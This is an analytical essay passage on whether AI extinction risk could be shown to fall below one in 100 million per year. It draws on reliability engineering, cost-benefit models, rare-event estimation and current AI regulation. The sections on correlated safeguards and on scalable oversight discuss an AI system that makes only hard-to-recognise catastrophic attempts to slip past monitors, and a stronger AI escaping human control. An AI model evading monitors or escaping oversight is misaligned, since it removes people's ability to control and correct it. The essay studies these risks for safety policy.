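Fossils provide a check on Ord's total. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reason from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk is μ per year, the chance of lasting that long is

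(1 − μ)^200,000

For μ = 1 in 14,000, this probability is less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. For μ = 1 in 87,000, it is about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a natural risk below one in 870,000 per year. Neither record is long enough to show that the risk is as low as Russell's threshold, because the same reasoning would require about 230 million years of survival.

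Natural risk is an odd guide to how much risk people should accept, because nobody chose it and governments pay to reduce it. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid wider than ten kilometres hits the Earth is about one in 1.5 million. Astronomers have now tracked nearly all of these asteroids, and Ord puts the chance for the next century below one in 150 million. Better asteroid tracking is no reason to require AI companies to become 100 times safer. The comparison does give a sense of scale, however. At Russell's threshold, AI would add about 1% to the natural risk in Ord's estimate, and humanity would have a 99% chance of avoiding extinction by AI for the next million years.

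A similar question arose before the first atomic test in 1945, when some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. It was 300 times Russell's yearly limit, though Compton was deciding about a single event during a world war. His account may be unreliable, because Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical work, insisted that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible and had never produced such a probability.

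The physicist Adrian Kent would set a far stricter limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), he examined claims that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. One team had used evidence from astronomy to put the risk below two in 100 million and considered this reassuring. Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths, which no laboratory would accept from an ordinary hazard. He argued that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation, the yearly risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about one in 10¹⁵, even if future generations are given no weight. He thought there was a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower if they are counted.

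One in 10¹⁵ is ten million times stricter than Russell's threshold, although Kent and Russell both start from the idea that extinction deserves the same care as lesser dangers. Part of the difference may be justified. A collider satisfies scientific curiosity, and delaying it for a few years would do the public almost no harm. If an AI system could cure diseases, that benefit could be weighed against the risk.

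### Reasons for a very low limit

Industries usually become safer by studying their accidents, which would be impossible after human extinction. Russell compares advanced AI to an aeroplane that carries the whole world, takes off without a test flight and never lands. Having no chance to learn from failure is a strong reason to be stricter about extinction than about any disaster from which people could recover, but how much stricter depends on the value of what would be lost.

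Most of the people at risk also have no say. A cancer patient may reasonably take a drug with a 1% chance of killing her, because she is ill and the choice is hers. In Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Russell calls it a dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone on Earth. This argument is persuasive, but it is mostly about who should set the risk limit rather than how low it should be. An elected government could ask its voters to accept a much higher limit. Even then, one country's voters could not consent for the rest of the world, and nobody can ask people who have not been born.

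Another reason for the threshold is consistency with other industries. Aviation regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and it seems strange to be more relaxed about a failure that would kill everyone. But airlines fly roughly 100 million hours a year, so this rule still permits one crash every ten years from each type of failure. Similar thresholds in different industries can therefore allow very different total risks, depending on how many hours, reactors or patients they apply to.

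### What waiting would cost

In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones asked what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does for people who already have a lot of it. In the version of Jones's model described below, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only about 22% better, so nobody should accept more than an 18% risk of death to get it. But someone with 40 years left who could have 80 would improve her life expectancy by taking any risk of death below 50%.

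Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the 1990s, takes this much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are already alive, and supposes that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. They would then live for about 1,400 years on average, instead of another 40 or so. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, developing it raises life expectancy whenever

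(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97%. Bostrom objects to the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Governments and companies could also wait until it is safer. Bostrom's more detailed models include this option, and in them the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also finds that people should often accept a high risk of catastrophe, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

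A rough calculation shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Safety researchers could plausibly achieve that every year if the risk is 10%. If the risk is one in 10,000, even eliminating it would save fewer lives than would be lost during the delay.

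Russell can reply that most of the benefits don't require the dangerous kind of AI. He told Handelsblatt that the most important result of recent years may be the models that predict how proteins fold, which have little to do with AGI. If specialised tools can deliver most of the cures, we would lose much less from a strict limit on superintelligence than Bostrom assumes. AI systems have since settled famous problems in mathematics. This makes it harder to argue that general models have little to offer science, but it doesn't show that medicine needs a superintelligence.

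AI could also reduce other threats to human survival. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over the next century, or about one in 3,000 per year. If AI-designed vaccines and monitoring cut this risk by only 1%, the yearly reduction would be more than 300 times Russell's limit. A rule based only on the harm AI causes could block a system that made extinction less likely overall. Some economists suggest that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face large risks but too poor to spend enough on preventing them, and that faster growth might be the safest way through it.

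A regulator could allow for this by limiting the net change in risk, but companies could easily abuse that rule. AI may also make engineered pandemics more likely, and a company seeking approval would have a strong incentive to emphasise the vaccines instead. Russell's version avoids this problem because it doesn't let developers use predicted benefits to offset the risks their systems create.

### How much future people count

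Jones has also worked out how much society should pay to reduce the risk. In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, people divide their income between consumption and safety. The best share s to spend on safety satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

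His full model gives larger numbers. He assumes that a 1% risk arrives after ten years, that safety spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's entire GDP on safety would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

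Jones gets these results without counting future generations at all, so nobody has to care about the distant future to want far more spent on AI safety. But the same model doesn't support Russell's threshold on that basis. With Jones's baseline values, the first dollar of safety spending is worthwhile only if

6.9 × 0.5 × δ × 120 > 1

The 6.9 reflects how quickly the first spending reduces the removable risk, 0.5 is the share that can be removed, and 120 is the value of remaining lives ten years from now. The condition holds only when δ is above about 0.24%. Russell's threshold allows a risk of one in ten million over the same ten years, about 24,000 times lower.

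Jones lets users of the model add a term for future generations to the value of remaining lives. To justify spending anything on a risk of one in ten million, this term would have to make the total about 24,000 times larger. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, and every future year of life counts equally. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so the future would contain 25,000 times as many years of life as they have left. Including those years lowers the model's cut-off almost exactly to Russell's threshold.

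The close match is a coincidence, because other reasonable assumptions lead somewhere else:

- If future lives count for 1% less with each year that passes, the entire future is worth only about 100 present years, however long it lasts. The cut-off is then about 0.1% over ten years, which is 10,000 times Russell's limit.
- If humanity could last until the Sun burns out, which is how Benthall describes the largest possible loss, the cut-off is thousands of times below Russell's limit.
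- If people who never come into existence lose nothing, as some philosophers believe, only present lives count and the cut-off stays at 0.24%.

So the threshold is hard to defend to someone who cares only about people alive today and believes that AI will bring large benefits, but it may not be strict enough for someone who counts future people equally. Campaigners who cite the number rarely mention that the right threshold depends on how much future people count, although this affects the result far more than the choice of nuclear figure.

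The calculation also depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk. Jones assumes that this is expensive at every level of risk. If a company could remove a small risk by deleting one dangerous feature, it should do so even if the risk is far below 0.24%.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, rather than to meet a single numerical limit. The idea goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. A company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. An early draft of the NRC's safety policy also considered cost, giving the agency's views on both the acceptable level of risk and the trade-off between safety and cost.

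Suppose an AI developer has reduced the yearly risk of extinction to one in 100 million. Under a fixed threshold, it can stop there. For the 340 million people in the United States, the remaining risk amounts to 3.4 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, eliminating that risk would be worth $34 million a year to Americans alone. If a better containment system would eliminate it for $5 million, the British rule would require the developer to install the system. The British rule can therefore require more than Russell does when further safety improvements are cheap.

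When safety is expensive, the rule can require much less. A developer might argue that no affordable precaution would reduce a 5% risk, and that it had therefore done everything reasonably practicable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive addresses this with two limits. It generally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, whatever the benefits. Below about one in a million, it considers the risk broadly acceptable and doesn't usually require further precautions. Between the two limits, companies must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

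These limits concern the risk to one person, and there are good reasons to be stricter about a risk that would kill everyone at once. Russell's threshold, a hundredth of the lower limit, is one way to account for them. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is 100 times the upper limit. A government that accepted his estimate could stop a company from building such a system without first deciding how much future people count or whether one in a million is strict enough. The exact threshold would matter only once a developer could make a credible case that the yearly risk was below about one in 10,000.

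## Whether anyone could show that the risk is below one in 100 million

A developer could try to show that its system meets Russell's threshold by testing it, calculating the risk from the failure rates of its parts, or arguing from theory that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Engineers and scientists use these methods successfully for larger risks, but at one in 100 million per year, each depends on something that nobody can check.

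### How long a test would take

The formula used for the 30,000 test invoices also applies to years of operation. If a system has the same independent chance p of failing each year, the probability that it runs for n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on p with 95% confidence, which is about 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 years without a failure, a developer could state that the yearly risk is below about three in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years without a failure.

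Running many copies of a system produces evidence faster if each failure harms only one customer. A million payment agents would accumulate 300 million system-years in 300 years. But Russell's limit applies to the whole world, so a million copies running for a year provide only one year of evidence about whether the world survives them.

We also can't estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. They would see that history whether the yearly risk had been one in 100 million or one in 100.

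Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give another way to see how little a clean record shows. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system's failure rate, the chance that it survives a further time t after running for a time T without failure is

T/(T + t)

ChatGPT has been available for four years, and an observer relying only on that record would put the risk of extinction in the next year at 20%. Nobody should believe the risk is that high, but anyone who thinks it is much lower must have reasons other than the four-year record. The observer would need a record of about 100 million years without extinction to reach Russell's threshold of one in 100 million.

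### What aircraft software taught engineers

Aircraft designers faced this problem more than 30 years ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. If it only just met this requirement, testers would have to run it for about 1.14 million years to expect one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

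Fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten it enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed the first bug, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large computer systems showing that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

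A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the record from before the repair no longer fully applies. This is a bigger problem for neural networks than for ordinary programs, since retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour can change billions of weights.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic message still held. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but engineers had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the results was correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a reactor planned for Britain could fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier British reactor.

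They reject the idea that nobody can justify a claim about software reliability beyond one fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. A payment program that handles a million requests an hour in a realistic simulation could complete 300 million trials without a failure in under two weeks, but nobody can simulate the world's response to a superintelligence this way.

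### How nuclear and aviation engineers reach small numbers

Reactor designers estimate the chance of a core melting with a fault tree, because waiting to see one melt could take 10,000 years. A fault tree is a diagram with the disaster at the top and the combinations of failures that could cause it below. Designers multiply the probabilities of failures that must all occur to cause the disaster, and add the probabilities of those that could each cause it alone. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small.

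Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once every ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. The yearly risk of losing all power is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Engineers can measure each of these numbers in a reasonable time. Power cuts are fairly common, and thousands of similar generators have been in service for decades.

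The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. Designers try to ensure this by putting the generators in separate buildings with separate fuel and cooling. But the method covers only the combinations of failures that somebody has thought of, and it works best for simple designs. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if few components interact and engineers can model the interactions simply.

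The method handles worn-out parts much better than design mistakes. Two generators with the same design mistake will fail together, however far apart they are. Software doesn't wear out, so all of its faults are design mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours excluded software faults.

### Two safeguards that fail together

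An AI developer might hope to reach one in 100 million in the same way. Suppose its system attempts one catastrophic action a year. A monitor that reads the system's messages misses one such attempt in 10,000, and so does a second safeguard that checks its actions. If they fail independently, both miss the attempt with probability

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

which is exactly Russell's threshold. The result changes a lot if anything connects the two failures:

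| Connection between the safeguards | Chance that both miss the attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| Both rely on an activity log that omits the attempt once in a million times | About 1 in a million |
| One attempt in 100 is hard to recognise; each safeguard misses 1% of these and catches all the others | 1 in a million |
| As above, but the AI system makes only attempts that are hard to recognise | 1 in 10,000 |

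In the second row, a fault 100 times rarer than a failure of either safeguard raises the total risk a hundredfold. In the third row, the safeguards share no equipment, but they tend to fail together because some attempts are harder to recognise than others. This is one explanation Littlewood and Strigini give for why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. In the last row, the second safeguard still misses only one hard attempt in 100, but the system has learned to avoid attempts that are easy to recognise.

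Butler and Finelli describe an experiment on ordinary software in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, the versions failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A developer can't easily test whether its own safeguards are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who ran the programs for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they assumed independence, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300. To show directly that two AI safeguards jointly miss fewer than one attempt in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million realistic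 attempts without a joint miss, so it would have to run the original test anyway.

### What is missing for AI

A fault tree for extinction would need a complete list of the ways AI could cause it. Nobody has one, and a system that can find new flaws in software may also find ways to cause extinction that its designers missed. Analysts can acknowledge this gap by adding a branch for "something we haven't thought of", but their guess for that branch will probably determine the overall risk estimate.

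The failure rates are missing too. A generator maker can count how often its generators fail to start, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can count how often a training method produces one that turns against people. A rate measured on today's models may not apply to their successors. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability for one group of users doesn't predict its reliability for another, even when the program stays the same.

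A company's good record is weak evidence as well. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

For a laboratory that had released 20 models without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next model causes one at 1/22, or about 4.5%. The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but developers build new models to be more capable.

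Smaller incidents could provide some of the missing data. If a risk model predicts one serious escape from a test environment every 100 years, and three happen in one year, the model is wrong. Comparing predictions with incidents is a good way to expose an estimate that is too low, but it can't confirm that the risk is below one in 100 million, because somebody still has to estimate how likely an escape is to cause extinction.

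### When the argument may be wrong

Physicists can sometimes defend a tiny probability without any failure data, by arguing from well-tested theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an estimate shouldn't be taken at face value. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in 100 million has really estimated P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

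P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument for an AI system arrives at exactly Russell's threshold. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.00000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The yearly risk is one in 100,000, or 1,000 times the threshold. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would still be one in 100,000 if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about particle experiments. The public can learn almost nothing from numbers that small, because the chance of a mistake is so much larger.

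If anything, a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the cases researchers have checked, even though they know lives depend on it. An argument with 30 steps, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of error, has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one mistake.

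The safety arguments for particle colliders had problems of this kind. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how one team of physicists changed its published limit on the risk of destroying the Earth by a factor of ten after Adrian Kent criticised the analysis. Another argument relied on the Earth having survived collisions with cosmic rays for billions of years. A collider in New York had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real.

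The 1% in the AI example is harder to justify. It matches the yearly average of Hubinger's estimate, but someone who finds extinction by AI far-fetched might put the risk at one in a million even if the safety argument is flawed. The second term would then be one in a billion and the total about 1.1 in 100 million, just above the threshold. But this low total depends on that person's opinion of the danger, which the developer's safety argument doesn't support.

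Ord and colleagues deny that their reasoning would forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They argue that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also accept that some very small probabilities are reliable. Lottery operators, for example, know the odds of winning because they designed the draw, and thousands of past draws support their model.

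A second, independent argument can also help a great deal. If each of two arguments has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% when both are flawed, that possibility adds only one in 100 million to the total risk. Physicists strengthened the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider this way. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy to rule out, and that dangerous black holes without a charge would already have destroyed dense stars. For AI, though, two safety arguments could easily share an assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

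### Whether a machine-checked proof escapes the problem

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into a wrong theory, a wrong model of the particular case, and a wrong calculation. A proof assistant such as Lean protects mainly against wrong calculations.

Suppose the theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a one-in-1,000 chance. The chance of at least one failure is about 0.21%. A perfect proof checker removes the calculation errors and lowers this to about 0.11%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% when the argument fails, the checker reduces the overall yearly risk from about 2.1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000. Halving the risk is worthwhile, but the result is still about 1,000 times the threshold. Real proof checkers aren't perfect, as the bug in Lean's kernel showed in July 2026.

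A proof gives much stronger assurance when the theory and the model behind it are simple. The payment program's proof relies on little more than the rules of a programming language and a correct description of the processor, and engineers can test both many millions of times. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they knew of no examples at the time. The payment program is that kind of problem, unlike human extinction.

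Proofs can still contribute to a small number. The software researchers Bev Littlewood and John Rushby studied systems that combine an ordinary safeguard with a second one so simple that it may have no faults at all. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that this design leads to an easy formula. In its simplest form,

Pr[both fail] ≤ Pr[the first fails] × Pr[the second has any fault]

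If a monitor misses one attempt in 10,000, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a proved gatekeeper has any fault, the chance that an attempt gets past both is at most one in 100 million. The developer doesn't have to show that the two safeguards fail on different attempts, since a gatekeeper without faults never fails, but it does have to assume that the monitor would be no worse if the gatekeeper had a fault. This assumption is false if the same people misunderstood the danger when they designed both.

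The developer also needs a reason to believe that the chance of a fault is only one in 10,000. Faults include specifications that leave out something important. Bursuc and his colleagues judged roughly a quarter of the specifications in their sample to be too weak or poorly translated. Better review would lower that rate, but nobody knows by how much. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such data would make proofs much more useful for estimating risk.

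### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Since 2024, AI researchers have developed ways to estimate some tiny probabilities with far fewer tests than the 3/n rule requires. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several of these methods on models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token, such as an unusual word, as the most likely continuation of a random text.

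Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each of eight types to get fairly accurate probabilities against which to check the estimates. They picked tokens that the model chose between once in 100,000 texts and once in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would nearly always miss the chosen token.

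The most successful methods used importance sampling, which deliberately draws texts that are more likely to cause the event and corrects for this afterwards. If a text is 1,000 times as common in the biased sample as in the original distribution, each event it causes counts as only a thousandth of an event. The average is correct in the long run, but the method has to find at least some texts that cause the event.

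Another method uses the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. It splits each set of numbers into two parts and combines parts from different texts, so 65,536 runs produce about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This can give an estimate of an event's probability even when no text in the sample causes the event. However, the method assumes that the two parts are independent, as a developer might assume two safeguards are.

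Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of eight steps has a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the whole event has a probability of one in 100 million. This method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token, and some were much too low. A safety inspector might reasonably prefer the recombination method because it tends to overestimate the risk.

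These experiments reached one in 100 million, but for a single token, in a small model, on random texts from a known distribution. That is a probability per text, whereas Russell's limit is per year. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a response that occurs once in 100 million messages would appear about 25 times a day. If a single such response could cause extinction, the developer would have to reduce its probability to about one in 10²⁰ per message to meet the yearly limit.

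Researchers have since studied larger models and more realistic failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, choosing the most likely token at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. They then altered the model's internal numbers to make harmful answers more common and corrected for the change with importance sampling, which let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But rewording a question, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

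Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their method has the model start many answers, pauses partway through, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drops some of the others. If it replaces one unfinished answer with ten copies, each copy counts for a tenth as much. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the answers, although a poor grouping can make a single estimate very unreliable. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly adapts methods that physicists and chemists developed to study rare events in matter.

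A developer also wants to know how a model will answer questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely each of a few hundred queries was to produce a bad answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They used the ten riskiest queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

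The forecasting method assumes that −ln p, where p is the probability of a bad answer to the riskiest query, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose −ln p is 16 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 12 for the riskiest of 1,000. The factor is 0.75, so the forecast is 9 for 10,000 queries and 6.75 for 100,000. The probability of a bad answer to the riskiest query would rise from about one in nine million for 100 queries to about one in 850 for 100,000.

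When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests. Across a wider set of forecasts of the worst query, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low. The largest deployments they simulated were up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. They didn't study new queries of a different kind, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model.

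All of these methods need a way to recognise the failure when it happens. A program can check whether an answer names a chemical, but no program can tell whether an answer will lead to extinction. The methods are more promising for the lower branches of a fault tree, for example to estimate how often a monitor misses a known type of attack. With good estimates of these rates, a developer could at least find its weakest safeguard.

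### A number that depends on its model

Other researchers have tried to directly calculate the risk of losing control. In 2025 Tegmark estimated that the probability of losing control in a race to AGI is more than 90%. He called this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, who had set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, models oversight as a series of contests. A trusted AI system oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and people stay in control only if the overseer wins every time. The model uses Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players.

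A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the 90% figure depends on the assumptions. If a system is 400 points stronger than its overseer, the standard Elo formula gives the overseer a 9% chance of winning, so the chance that people lose control is 91%. Now suppose overseeing is easier than escaping by the equivalent of 400 points, and developers close the gap in two steps of 200. The overseer then has a 76% chance of winning each contest and a 58% chance of winning both, so the chance of losing control drops to 42%. Nobody has measured this advantage for a superintelligence, but the calculation can still show which plans for oversight are better than others.

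### If nobody can meet the limit

Supporters of the threshold could accept all these difficulties and reply that it is working as intended, because no developer should release a system that it cannot show is safe enough. The safety engineers Littlewood and Strigini recognized this option in 2011, writing that when nobody can validate a requirement, a system can either be deployed with only limited confidence that it is safe "or not be deployed".

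This reply is consistent with putting the burden of proof on the developer. It also doesn't require anyone to measure a risk as small as one in 100 million, because a regulator can reject a system whose estimated risk is far higher.

The limit also wouldn't stop all AI. A program that sorts photographs, like Ord's pencil, has no plausible way to cause extinction, so there is almost no risk even if the safety argument is badly flawed. In practice, the threshold would prohibit systems that could plausibly cause a catastrophe and allow those that couldn't.

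But a limit that works this way is a poor safety test. Suppose one company has a system with a true yearly risk of 1%, and another spends ten years reducing the risk of a similar system to one in a billion. If neither can prove its figure, both are refused, and the second company gains nothing from its work. People who want a prohibition can argue for one directly, as Sanders and Casar do, and voters can judge it as a prohibition. Calling a prohibition a numerical standard suggests that it would reward better engineering.

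Littlewood and Strigini also mentioned setting a less strict requirement, at least at first, and openly treating the decision as a political one about acceptable risk. They were more worried that officials would keep the strict number but stop asking for evidence that matched it. They thought this had happened in the certification of aircraft software, where the rules required a tiny probability of failure, everyone agreed that nobody could demonstrate it, and regulators accepted weaker evidence. If an AI regulator did the same with one in 100 million, the public could easily believe that somebody had shown the risk to be that low.

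## How regulators could apply a proof requirement

As of December 2026, neither EU nor US federal law requires developers to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe or sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Companies mostly have to describe how they will manage the risk and then do what they described. A regulator who wanted proof would face several practical problems, some of which aviation authorities have already encountered with machine learning.

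### Rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Every frontier model was above that threshold in mid-2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Providers must test these models (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

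*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary (drafters' statement, artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a company can choose another way. Companies that sign it must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable tiers of risk for each, and may release a model only if every risk is acceptable.

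CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They have to decide in advance, which stops them from relaxing the limit when a finished model exceeds it. But a company could adopt Russell's one in 100 million, choose a limit 1,000 times looser, or define its tiers without any probabilities. The code's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, releasing a model in stages, and techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", but providers don't have to use those techniques.

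California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that legislation increasingly relies on such frameworks to hold companies to account. They used 65 criteria to work out what 12 companies had committed to.

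Federal policy is voluntary. The Next Web reports that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 invites companies to submit models for government review 30 days before release, whereas an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

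1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work as intended.
3. An external auditor who assesses the same thing independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and makes sure problems get fixed.

Deadlines were set in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

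The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have standards to audit against, and those standards will be the company's own. An auditor can confirm that a monitor works as designed even if the design would miss most dangerous behaviour. The accord sets no maximum acceptable risk, so auditors have no limit to compare the remaining risk with.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to write something closer to a safety case, but only for its own use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

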